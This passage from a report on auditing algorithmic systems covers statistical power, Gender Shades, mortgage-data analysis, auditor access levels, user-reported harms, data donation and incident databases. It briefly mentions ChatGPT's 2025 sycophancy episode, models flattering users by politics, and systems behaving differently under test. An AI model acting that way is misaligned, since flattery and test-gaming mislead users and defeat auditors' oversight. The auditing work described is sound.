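|---|---|
| Denial rates of 10% and 15% | 680 per group |
| Denial rates of 10% and 12.5% | 2,500 per group |
| 10% and 15%, with ten groups each compared with a reference group | 1,160 per group |
| 10% and 15%, where the group with more denials is 5% of applicants | 415 from that group, 8,300 in all |
| 10% and 15%, where the group with more denials is 1% of applicants | 400 from that group, 40,000 in all |

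Small groups are a particular problem for audits based on records, because the auditor cannot create more applicants. Adding people from the larger group helps at first, but the auditor still needs about 400 people from the smaller group, no matter how many there are from the larger one.

Another problem is that testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a lender treats everyone alike and an auditor runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The table uses the simplest correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Combining race with sex and age produces dozens of groups, many of them small, so both problems arise together.

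Matched queries can require far fewer cases. Suppose that changing the name turns an approval into a denial in 5% of pairs and never turns a denial into an approval. The denial rates could again be 10% and 15%, but about 160 pairs would be enough, because the two applications in each pair have the same strengths and weaknesses. If the software is so erratic that its two decisions in a pair are unrelated, the advantage disappears and the auditor needs nearly 700 pairs.

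### Gender Shades and its aftermath

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. Existing collections of test faces were mostly light-skinned, 79.6% in one and 86.2% in another, so an overall score could hide poor results on darker-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In April and May 2017 they ran the same photographs through all three products. They accessed the products as a software developer would, through the interfaces sold to developers, rather than as an ordinary user.

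| Product | Error rate, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Gap between best and worst groups, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |

The first three columns of figures are from 2017. The collection included about 270 darker-skinned women, far more than needed to detect gaps of 20 or 30 points but too few to reliably measure a gap of one or two points.

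The faces belonged to different people and the photographs varied in quality, so this was not a matched design. European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures than African ones, which might have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone, which were of good quality and included many skin types. Microsoft's product made no errors on these photographs except on darker-skinned women, for whom the error rate was 23.8%, so poor photographs could not fully account for the result. Skin colour may not have been the direct cause either, because it could correlate with facial features or hairstyles that were rare in the products' training data.

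The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named them in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original audit, had much higher error rates for the same group, at 31.4% and 22.5%. *Saving Face* (2020) later found a similar pattern. Clarifai's product, which no one had publicly audited for this task, had notably larger disparities than those of Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been publicly audited by then.

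These comparisons suggest that publicly naming companies led them to fix the problem, although the companies were not a random sample and some might have improved anyway. In August 2018 the researchers had not yet shared the *Gender Shades* faces, so the companies had probably not trained on them. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports accuracy on these faces of at least 93.4% for Microsoft and 96.7% for Amazon in every group, but warns that the companies may by then have used the faces in training. On a different collection, Amazon's accuracy for one group was 92.9%. In June 2022, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Microsoft would retire the features that inferred gender, age and emotional state from faces.

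### The Markup's mortgage analysis

*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation, studied unequal treatment without sending any queries. US lenders must report their mortgage applications to the federal government, which publishes most of the details. The Markup started with more than 17 million records from 2019 and kept only applications for conventional loans from people buying a home to live in. It also dropped applications without a clear outcome, which left 2,433,071 that lenders had either funded or denied.

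The team then fitted a regression with 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount and property value. Lenders had criticised an earlier analysis for omitting applicants' debts relative to their income and their borrowing relative to the home's value. Both had since become public, so the new model included them. Black applicants were still 1.8 times as likely to be denied as similar white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

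"Times as likely" is slightly misleading because the model estimates odds, the chance of a denial divided by the chance of an approval. If lenders deny 10% of white applicants, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 1.8 gives a denial rate of 16.7%, which is 1.67 times the original rate. The difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of denial rates is small when denials are rare and grows as they become more common.

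Even with 2.4 million mortgage applications in the data, 709 of 959 metropolitan and smaller urban areas had too few for meaningful results. The Markup found disparities in 89 areas, counting only groups whose odds of denial were at least 1.5 times those of white applicants. According to The Markup's *Dozens of Mortgage Lenders Showed Significant Disparities. Here Are the Worst* (2021), only the top 1% of more than 5,500 lenders handled enough applications for individual analysis. A small lender could treat a group badly for years without handling enough applications for this method to detect it.

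The industry's main objection was that the public records contain no credit scores. This gap is serious because, among applicants for one common type of conventional loan, the median score was 35 points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. But Martinez notes that the federal regulator, which can see the scores, found higher denial rates for people of colour even after controlling for credit scores. One lender, Fairway, said its own analysis, which included credit data, showed no significant disparities, but outsiders could not check that claim against the public records. Ky and Lim (2022), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, used the confidential version of the records to estimate denial gaps for 2018 to 2020, which shows how much the analyses researchers can do depend on the data they can access.

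Adding variables does not always make an analysis fairer. If credit scoring puts some groups at a disadvantage, holding scores constant removes that disadvantage from the estimate. This makes sense when the question is whether a lender treated people with the same score equally, but it would understate the total disadvantage that Black applicants face. Dropping withdrawn applications could also hide harm. Researchers and advocates told The Markup that some lenders had delayed applications until people gave up, which kept the official denial rate low.

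The records also don't distinguish the software's decisions from those of staff. Many lenders use automated underwriting, and the public file lists the system but not its decision, which staff can override. The Markup could therefore measure disparities in lending, but not how much an algorithm contributed to them.

### What each level of access reveals

Auditors describe their access in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and observing outputs, and white-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. The meaning of "grey-box" varies. Casper and colleagues use it for a limited view of the model's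 internals, such as the probabilities behind its answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's internals. Readers of an audit that reports grey-box access may therefore want to ask for a list of the materials.

| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
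|---|---|---|
| Queries | That a fault exists, and how often it occurs on the chosen inputs | Why it occurs and which real users have met it |
| Decision records or logs | How outcomes differ among actual users | The cause, if the records omit something relevant |
| Documents, code and training data | How the developer built the system and what it knew | How the finished system behaves |
| Model internals | Which parts of the model produce a fault, and whether it has hidden abilities | How the surrounding product and its users affect the result |

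An auditor can check some claims about a system using queries alone. In an example from *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an auditor adds noise to pictures and counts an image classifier's errors to check whether it stays accurate. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access. Code or training data alone cannot replace it, because the same data can produce many models that behave differently.

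But queries reveal little about a developer's decisions. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. A whistleblower made this public in 2021. An outsider with automated accounts might have seen more angry posts, but would have needed internal documents to learn the weights and when the company knew about the problem.

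Auditors also struggle to prove with queries that a fault is absent. If 1,000 randomly chosen queries produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and unusual inputs outside the sample remain untested. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Auditors can use queries to look for examples of this, but with white-box access they can also check whether the model's internal state records that the user is liberal or conservative. Finding no such record is stronger evidence that the model will not flatter users in this way, although such methods are still imperfect. Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether harmful abilities return.

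The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, because Cen and Alur accept that some questions require more than queries. A good set of queries or records may be enough to audit unequal denial rates, but it would be weak evidence that a model has no dangerous abilities.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors' access to the most advanced systems is often limited to queries and depends on the developer's discretion. Developers worry about leaks, but Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the company's offices or test the model remotely without being able to copy it. Even with full access, auditors can't inspect records the developer never kept, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes incomplete documentation and poor logging as common obstacles.

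Practice also lags behind theory. Davis and colleagues found 58 documents on audits that examined how the parts of a system work together, not only the model. Nearly two-thirds of these documents proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

### Updates and long use

Like benchmark scores, audit results go out of date when a system changes, as the *Gender Shades* error rates did within about a year. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor systems continuously. This brings back the problem of repeated testing. If nothing is wrong, an auditor who runs an independent test every month at the 5% level still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A system may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

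Personalisation is harder to test from outside. Cha argues that many audits of generative AI use simulated conversations in which the model has no memory of the user, so they can miss harms that build up over long use rather than appearing in a single reply. An automated account with a long history would be closer to real use, but the tester would still have to decide in advance what the simulated user says and what counts as harm.

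People in the same demographic group can also disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and one person's view may change. Cha imagines a user who at first likes getting food suggestions from their own culture but later finds them reductive. If the suggestions were identical both times, an auditor who compared only the outputs would find no difference, and would learn of the problem only by asking the user.

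## Collecting the experiences of individuals

People who use a system can notice problems that an outside tester would not think to look for. Researchers, companies and campaigners collect these users' experiences in several ways, from reading social media posts to copying years of data from their accounts. The method determines what each record contains, and therefore whether anyone can count the records, compare them or calculate a rate from them.

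### Public complaints

Some Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic picture cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, describe how people then tried the cropping on other images, posted the results and replied to one another with further evidence, some of it against the suspicion. Nobody had organised this. Shen and colleagues (2021) called this kind of activity "everyday algorithm auditing". In another case, people found that a Google image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned mostly photographs of Black women.

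Users often detect such problems because of their background or their work. According to Dai and colleagues, some people noticed during the sycophancy episode of April 2025 that ChatGPT had also become worse at quantitative tasks.

When a user's experience is recorded as a social media post, the record usually includes a screenshot and a count of likes. It seldom includes the settings or the earlier conversation, and the reader cannot always tell whether the user provoked the reply. Counting posts is an unreliable way to measure how common a fault is, because one fault may attract thousands of reposts while an equally common one attracts none. People also post for different reasons, such as to get a fault fixed or to test a theory. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that the users involved may have no explicit goal, or no consistent one.

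Where reports appear also matters. Dai and colleagues suspect that OpenAI responded less decisively to reports of delusions partly because they appeared on Reddit and in magazine features, which present individual stories and show less clearly than likes and reposts on X how many people agree.

### Organised user audits

Researchers can also recruit users and ask them to look for problems. DeVos and colleagues worked with 23 people in three stages. Each participant first spent about an hour searching Google Images for harmful results while thinking aloud. For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible harms in any algorithmic system they used. Finally, groups met to discuss some of the cases.

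The diaries produced 160 reports with supporting evidence, on subjects that included race, gender, age, disability and politics. Participants received $5 per report, up to $30 each, so at least 22 reports were unpaid. The total doesn't measure how common harm is, because participants were partly looking for it and the researchers had deliberately defined it broadly. But the researchers knew who wrote each report and had asked about each person's background, so they could study which people noticed which problems.

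The sample was skewed despite the researchers' efforts to balance it. None of the 65 people who filled in the screening form called themselves very conservative. The study had half as many men as women, even though the researchers invited every man who applied. They suspect that the topic appeals most to people affected by algorithmic bias.

Group discussion helped because individuals were often unsure what they had found. Dai and colleagues note that some participants could not decide whether a behaviour was harmful without knowing what other people had experienced.

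Some audits give users more technical help. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that guides people without technical training through forming a hypothesis, finding evidence and communicating the result. Its tool, IndieLabel, lets users audit Perspective API, widely used software that scores how toxic a comment is. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reports that a group of laypeople found the problems experts had already identified and some biases nobody had flagged. Each record here is a small audit with its own argument, so a reader would normally check whether the argument holds rather than count how many people made it.

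Community knowledge can also lead an auditor to look for omissions, which a check for false statements might miss. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu in Hawaiʻi, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In one example, ChatGPT answered a question about Captain James Cook by describing how Hawaiians welcomed him at first, how tensions grew and how he died there in 1779. The answer left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

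The educators wanted tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and let them flag bad answers. They cared about a source's genealogy, meaning where its knowledge came from and through whom. An ordinary citation would not include this. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should audit together instead of leaving the work to isolated users. Their workshops produced designs rather than a working service, and flagging answers would take time that teachers already lack.

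### Donated data: RegretsReporter

In data donation, people hand over records that their browser or account already holds, sometimes together with their opinions. In 2019 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published 28 stories from people who regretted what YouTube had shown them. Mozilla could not tell from these stories how often this happened, so in 2020 it released a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to collect donated data about YouTube's recommendations. *YouTube Regrets* (2021) reports the results.

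A volunteer who regretted watching a video clicked an icon to open a form. The extension filled in the video's title, description and view count, and recorded how the volunteer had reached it, such as through a search or a recommendation. The volunteer could add a category, a comment and a severity rating, and could also send a trail of up to five YouTube pages from the previous five hours. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. Because these counts included volunteers who never reported anything, Mozilla could calculate the number of reports per video watched, which most collections of complaints don't allow.

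Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people took part, and 1,662 of them (4.4%) sent a total of 3,362 reports. Recommendations had led to 71% of the reported videos. The rates are better evidence than this share, which proves little on its own because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of viewing time.

| Videos watched | Regrets per 10,000 videos |
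|---|---|
| Reached through a search | 9.6 |
| Reached through a recommendation | 13.9 |
| In countries where English is the main language | 11.0 |
| In other countries | 17.5 |

Mozilla describes the rate for recommendations as 40% higher than for searches, though the published figures imply 45%. Some difference between the two rates is to be expected, since people who search choose the subject themselves. The trails are more informative about the recommendations. In 43.3% of the cases with a trail, reviewers judged the regretted video completely unrelated to what the volunteer had been watching. One volunteer watching an Art Garfunkel music video got a recommendation for a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate.

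The 60% difference between countries is too large to be due to chance. Brazil, Germany and France each had more than 20 regrets per 10,000 videos. But the extension inferred volunteers' countries from their internet addresses and did not record their languages, and Mozilla accepts that people in different cultures may report differently. The volunteers in Brazil may also have been different kinds of people from those in the United States.

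Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could report any bad experience. Research assistants at the University of Exeter assessed 1,141 of the reports against YouTube's rules. From this Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. Within that group, 36% of the non-English videos were about the pandemic, compared with 14% of the English ones. The group would have contained only about 140 videos, so this comparison is much less precise than the one between countries.

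Two decisions about the data also affected the results. Mozilla excluded two volunteers who had sent 231 and 109 reports, when the next most active had sent 65. It also stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, reasoning that the person had probably stopped using the form. The second decision is sensible, but it raises every rate. If someone sends ten reports while watching 10,000 videos, and Mozilla discards 4,000 of them, the rate rises from 10 to 16.7 per 10,000. Comparisons between rates are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

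YouTube responded to the findings in public statements. According to Dai and colleagues, the company never disclosed whether the findings had led it to change its algorithm, which makes the project's effect hard to measure. Mozilla published another report in September 2022 on how much control users have over YouTube's recommendations.

### Donated data: FairFare

FairFare, a tool that collects pay records from Uber drivers, grew out of a Colorado union's failed attempt in 2023 to get the state to pass a bill regulating transparency in ride-hailing work. Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) report in *FairFare* that some organisers blamed the defeat on poor preparation. Lobbyists for the platforms could cite internal data, while organisers for drivers usually have only anecdotes and screenshots.

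The researchers and the union first had to choose what to measure. Drivers suspected that platforms designed bonus offers to be hard to earn, but to record an offer they would have had to take a screenshot within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. The partners settled on the take rate, the share of a fare that the platform keeps. The researchers proposed that passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain and the platform might then deactivate the driver's account, which is in effect dismissal.

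FairFare instead uses Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves payroll records. A driver consents, connects their Uber account, and Argyle copies the trip history and refreshes it daily. To check the data, one researcher ordered rides from another who drove for Uber, and Argyle's figures matched what both had seen in the app. The project left out Lyft because its data did not show what passengers paid. For each ride, the researchers calculated

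take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tip) × 100

They dropped rides with a negative take rate, which can occur when a discount makes the platform lose money. Dropping these rides raises the average take rate somewhat.

The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts provided 76,625 usable rides from 2017 to 2024. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, including a $2.82 tip, and the platform's fees averaged $7.44. The take rate averaged 30% across rides, but dividing the average fees by the average payment excluding the tip gives 34%. The two can differ because the average across rides gives a $6 trip the same weight as a $60 one. The take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024, so neither figure describes the whole period well.

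Before showing drivers their own results, FairFare asked them to estimate Uber's take rate. Their average guess was 55%, but the actual figure for these drivers was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. If the union had only surveyed its members, it would have entered negotiations with a figure that Uber could easily refute. The records still supported the drivers' complaint that Uber kept more than they considered fair.

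Other findings need more caution. Calacci and colleagues report that airport trips had a higher take rate than other trips, based on the most common value, which was 28.5% for airport trips and 27.2% for others. But the average for airport trips was 29%, slightly below the average for all rides. The 45 drivers also contributed about 1,700 rides each on average, so a test that treats every ride as independent will overstate how much the data reveal about other drivers.

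Colorado's SB 24-75, signed in June 2024, required platforms from February 2025 to show on one screen after each ride what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. Drivers can now work out the split. The law does not mention or cap take rates, and it sets no minimum pay.

Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with "direct legislative impact". Calacci and colleagues report more cautiously that organisers told them the data had helped shape the bill's language and prepare them better for negotiations, but that the researchers could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. This evidence comes from an interview with two organisers who hoped to keep working with the team, and one of the researchers also worked part-time for the union. The organisers found it especially useful to have extreme examples that the averages hid, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more.

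By November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the United States had donated records of over 800,000 rides to FairFare. Donated records like these can be added up because each has the same fields and comes from a known account. However, they describe only the donors, and they can be used only for questions that the fields cover. For example, FairFare's trip records could not show whether Uber offered some drivers better rides than others.

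### Flaw disclosure

Computer security has long had procedures for reporting a weakness in a product so that its maker can fix it. Longpre and colleagues proposed similar procedures for AI in 2025. According to Dai and colleagues, this work includes a legal and policy overview, a classification of existing ways to disclose flaws, and a sample process with a worksheet for the person reporting.

In flaw disclosure, each report describes a flaw, ideally in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it. One good report may be enough to get the flaw repaired. If 200 more people report the same flaw, an engineer may close their reports as duplicates. An evaluator would want to keep them, with their dates, because they help show how many people the flaw affects and whether it is spreading. The number of reports also depends partly on how many skilled people are looking for flaws and whether they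 are paid. Dai and colleagues suggest that an aggregated reporting system should adopt much of the process of flaw disclosure and add the step of interpreting reports together.

### Why an incident database cannot give a rate

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that volunteers and researchers started in 2020, inspired partly by the shared lists of software vulnerabilities used in computer security. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports from the press and other outside sources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news headlines about AI from around the world.

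An incident database cannot be used to calculate a harm rate, because it records neither the total number of harmful events a system caused nor the number of times people used it. It includes an event only if a journalist or someone else wrote about it, and some entries do not describe a malfunction. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans who used face recognition despite a ban. The alleged harm was the decision to use the software, so the entry would belong in the database even if every match had been correct.

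Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has one entry for the scandal, but an editor could defend a separate entry for each family. The start date is unclear because nobody knows exactly when the faulty component entered the process, and so is the end date, because the harm continued for families whose children went into foster care.

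*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a harder case. The database had received at least nine reports about face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but none documented a misidentification, so the rules at the time did not allow editors to list the system as an incident. If people later reported every misidentification, giving each its own entry would overwhelm the editors. The paper therefore proposes two more categories. An "issue" is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A "variant" is a further event with the same system, causes and kind of harm as a known incident. The first misidentification at the checkpoints would become an incident, and later ones would be listed as its variants.

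This saves work, but it makes the number of incidents an even worse measure of how many harms occurred. Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 people the same dangerous advice, and two self-driving cars crash for different reasons. The database could record one incident for the chatbot and two for the cars. Counting variants would help only if people reported them all, and Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that popular language models could produce thousands of similar errors.

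Some harms have no obvious individual victim. One entry alleges that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say which viewers this harmed, or how many. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harms, which people can observe and verify, from intangible ones such as violations of privacy or democratic norms. The distinction makes entries easier to compare, but Paeth and colleagues found that annotators who applied the centre's categories sometimes disagreed, partly because their cultural and personal backgrounds differed.

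These databases are more useful as collections of precedents. A hospital or police force considering a system can look up what has gone wrong elsewhere. Even one well-documented entry can show that a kind of harm is possible.

### Designing a reporting form

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit and wants residents to report problems with it. It must first decide who may report. If it accepts reports only from users, it can compare the number of reports with the number of conversations. If it also accepts them from relatives and advice workers, it will hear about people who did not realise that the chatbot had misled them, or who could not fill in the form. But two reports may describe the same event, and the city will find it harder to state the size of the affected population. The city should also let people report a problem that developed over several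 conversations, since a form that asks for one bad answer would exclude it.

The city faces a similar choice in wording the main question. "Did the chatbot give you a wrong payment date?" produces answers that staff can count at once, but misses every other fault. "What went wrong?" lets people report problems that nobody expected, though they will differ on what to include, as they did with Mozilla's regrets. The city could ask the open question first and offer a list of categories afterwards, so that the list does not influence the accounts, though someone will still have to read them.

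A transcript lets staff check what the chatbot said and try to reproduce it. The form could attach the conversation automatically, along with the date and details that residents are unlikely to know, such as the software version and settings. But a conversation about housing benefit may contain details of someone's income, health or family, and some people will abandon the form rather than share it. The transcript also omits what happened next, so only the resident can explain, for example, that they missed a deadline because of the answer.

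To find out whether the chatbot treats some groups worse, the city needs to know which groups the people who file reports belong to. It also needs comparable figures for all users, such as how many are over 70. Each extra question on the form may put people off reporting. Making the questions optional keeps more people reporting but leaves gaps in the data, and those who skip the questions may differ from those who answer.

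Paying for reports should produce more of them, including some from people who would not otherwise take the time. It may also attract people who search for trivial faults or invent them. A cap like the one DeVos and colleagues used limits what one person can gain. Paying only for confirmed problems discourages invention, but it also discourages residents who are unsure whether they have found a problem, and their reports may be the first sign of something new. Instead of paying drivers, FairFare showed them a summary of their own take rates. The city could offer to have staff check the chatbot's answer, which many residents would probably value more than a small payment.

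People are more likely to report again if they learn that something happened as a result. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the companies concerned, which must respond. The city could also publish the most common complaints. This would help residents recognise a problem they had taken for their own mistake, but a sudden rise in reports about payment dates might then reflect the publicity rather than a worse chatbot. Private replies mostly avoid this effect but take more staff time. How the city advertises the form also affects which reports it receives, because a button beside each answer and a social media campaign will reach different people, who may also differ in their willingness to report.

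Anonymous forms protect people who fear consequences, such as residents who depend on the office they are criticising. But staff cannot ask an anonymous reporter for missing details, and may not notice that one person has sent 50 reports. FairFare stored names and contact details in a separate table with restricted access, kept trip records elsewhere and let drivers delete all their data. This let the researchers link a driver's rides over time, but a court could still order them to reveal who had taken part, and drivers also had to trust Argyle. Organisers said that some drivers remained wary even after the union repeatedly encouraged them to join.

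## What a set of reports says about the true rate of harm

The city receives a report about its housing benefit chatbot only if something goes wrong, or seems to, and the person affected decides to report it. The number of reports therefore depends on both the rate of harm and people's willingness to report it. Suppose the chatbot serves 10,000 people over 70 and 10,000 people under 30, and each group sends 50 reports. It may have misled 100 people in each group, half of whom reported it. Or it may have misled 200 of the older users, a quarter of whom reported it, and 100 of the younger users, half of whom did. Older users face twice the risk of younger users in the second case, but the city receives 50 reports from each group in both cases.

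Real reporting rates can differ far more than this. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018) compared the victims in nine US consumer fraud cases with the complaints about the companies. One company had 12.3 million victims, who typically lost less than $100, and 4,271 complaints. Another had 1,801 victims, who lost about $2,800 on average, and 259 complaints. The first had about 16 times as many complaints as the second but more than 6,800 times as many victims.

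### From a share of reports to relative risk

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work out what reports can prove about a group's risk when nobody knows exactly how often people report. They use the report-to-incidence ratio, the rate of reporting divided by the rate of harm. If a system harms 2% of its users and 1% of users send a report, the ratio is 0.5. Because mistaken reports also count, the ratio can differ from the share of victims who report, and it can be greater than 1.

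In the derivation, R means that a person reports, Y that they suffer the harm, and G that they belong to the group. P(G) is then the group's base share, and P(G | R) is its share of the reports. Bayes' rule states that

P(R | G) = P(G | R) × P(R) ÷ P(G)

Dividing both sides by P(R) gives

P(R | G) ÷ P(R) = P(G | R) ÷ P(G)

A group's reporting rate relative to the average equals its share of the reports divided by its share of the base population. The administrator can calculate this ratio without knowing how many victims don't report. For example, a group that makes up 10% of users and sends 20% of the reports is reporting at twice the average rate.

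The next step brings in harm. By definition, a reporting rate equals the rate of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio. Writing ρ(G) for the group's ratio and ρ for the whole population's, this means that

share of reports ÷ base share = relative risk × (ρ(G) ÷ ρ)

If the administrator is willing to assume that the group's ratio is at most b times the average, it follows that

relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ base share) ÷ b

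For the group with 10% of users and 20% of reports, b = 1.5 gives a relative risk of at least 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, so the system harms members of this group at least a third more often than it harms the average user. With b = 2, the lower limit is 1, and the reports do not show that the group is harmed more often, because a greater readiness to report could explain the whole excess.

The average here is taken over all users, including the group's own members, which limits how high the group's relative risk can be. A group that makes up 80% of users cannot have a relative risk above 1.25, even if it suffers all the harm. The method is therefore better at finding harm to minorities.

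It also cannot show that a group is safe, only that it is at higher risk. A group with 10% of users and 5% of reports has a relative risk of 2 if its report-to-incidence ratio is a quarter of the average. To rule this out, the administrator would need a limit on how much the group under-reports, which b does not provide.

An auditor cannot determine the right value of b from the reports alone. Dai, Gradu and colleagues explored plausible values by simulating complaints from the mortgage records that The Markup had analysed. They defined harm as being denied a loan despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

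| Who reports | Ratio at the 95th percentile of groups, relative to average | Highest ratio, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly denied applicants with healthy debts | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Every denied applicant | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Mostly denied applicants with unhealthy debts | 1.8 | 2.7 |

In the middle row, all groups are equally inclined to complain, yet one group's ratio is still 2.3 times the average. This is because the groups differ in how many of their denials went to people with unhealthy debts, whose reports do not correspond to harm as defined. The assumption b = 1.5 would hold for about 95% of the groups in that row. But the few exceptions are over-represented among the reports for reasons unrelated to harm, which makes them the groups most likely to cause a false alarm.

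### From reports to an absolute rate

A relative risk of 1.33 could mean that a system harms four people in ten instead of three, or four in a million instead of three. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore derive a second result, which gives the incidence of harm in a group. It requires two reporting rates for the group, each expressed as a multiple of the average reporting rate in the whole population. T is the rate for members who suffered the harm, and F is the rate for members who did not. If I is the share of the group that suffered it, then

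share of reports ÷ base share = T × I + F × (1 − I)

Solving for I gives

I = (share of reports ÷ base share − F) ÷ (T − F)

The solution requires T to be greater than F, so harmed people must be more likely to report than unharmed people. In the paper's example, a group reports at 1.5 times the average rate. Its unharmed members report at the average rate (F = 1), and its harmed members report at twice that rate (T = 2). The incidence is then (1.5 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1), or 0.5, so the system has harmed half the group.

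This figure depends heavily on T, and 2 is low for a rare harm because the average reporting rate includes the many people who have nothing to report. If a system harms 1% of people and only they report, their reporting rate is 100 times the average. Raising T to 20 while keeping F at 1 reduces the incidence in the example from 50% to 2.6%. If F is 1.5, false reports alone could account for the excess, and the incidence could be zero. An administrator who has no evidence about T and F can get almost any answer from this formula.

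### Estimating how many people report

Duplicate reports can sometimes show whether an area has more incidents or just more reporting. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) studied residents' reports about street trees in New York. The city learns of a fallen branch only when someone reports it, but it can then count how many other people report the same branch before an inspector arrives. If these further reports come quickly, people in that neighbourhood report readily, regardless of how many branches fall there. Liu and colleagues proved that without the duplicates, the reports could not be used to separate the rate of incidents from the rate of reporting.

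If people report each incident independently and at a constant rate, the estimate is

reporting rate = number of further reports ÷ total time observed after the first reports

Suppose three branches lie in the street for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report, and residents report them one, two and three more times. Those six further reports in 60 days average one every 10 days, so a branch in this area typically lies there for about 10 days before anyone reports it. The calculation leaves out the first reports because every incident the city knows about has one, so including them would make residents seem quicker to report than they are.

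Liu and colleagues combined this idea with a regression on 81,638 incidents. They estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. They checked the method on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias, whose approximate time was known because the storm struck on 4 August 2020. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay, the groups' average estimated and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to compare areas or types of problem, but not to tell when a particular incident happened.

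The method needs several people to encounter the same event independently, and Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in an apartment. Most chatbot errors are also private. If 200 residents report the same wrong payment date, the chatbot has misled each of them separately, so the number of reports depends on both how often it made the error and how readily people complain. Duplicate reports would be more informative for an AI-written notice on a station screen, which hundreds of passengers can see.

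The administrator can estimate how often users report private errors by following up a random sample of them. The city could choose 1,000 people who had used its chatbot, check the answers they received, and ask whether they had reported a problem. If the chatbot had misled 40 of them and four of those 40 had reported it, the estimated reporting rate would be 10%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 24%, and separate estimates for each age group would be even less certain.

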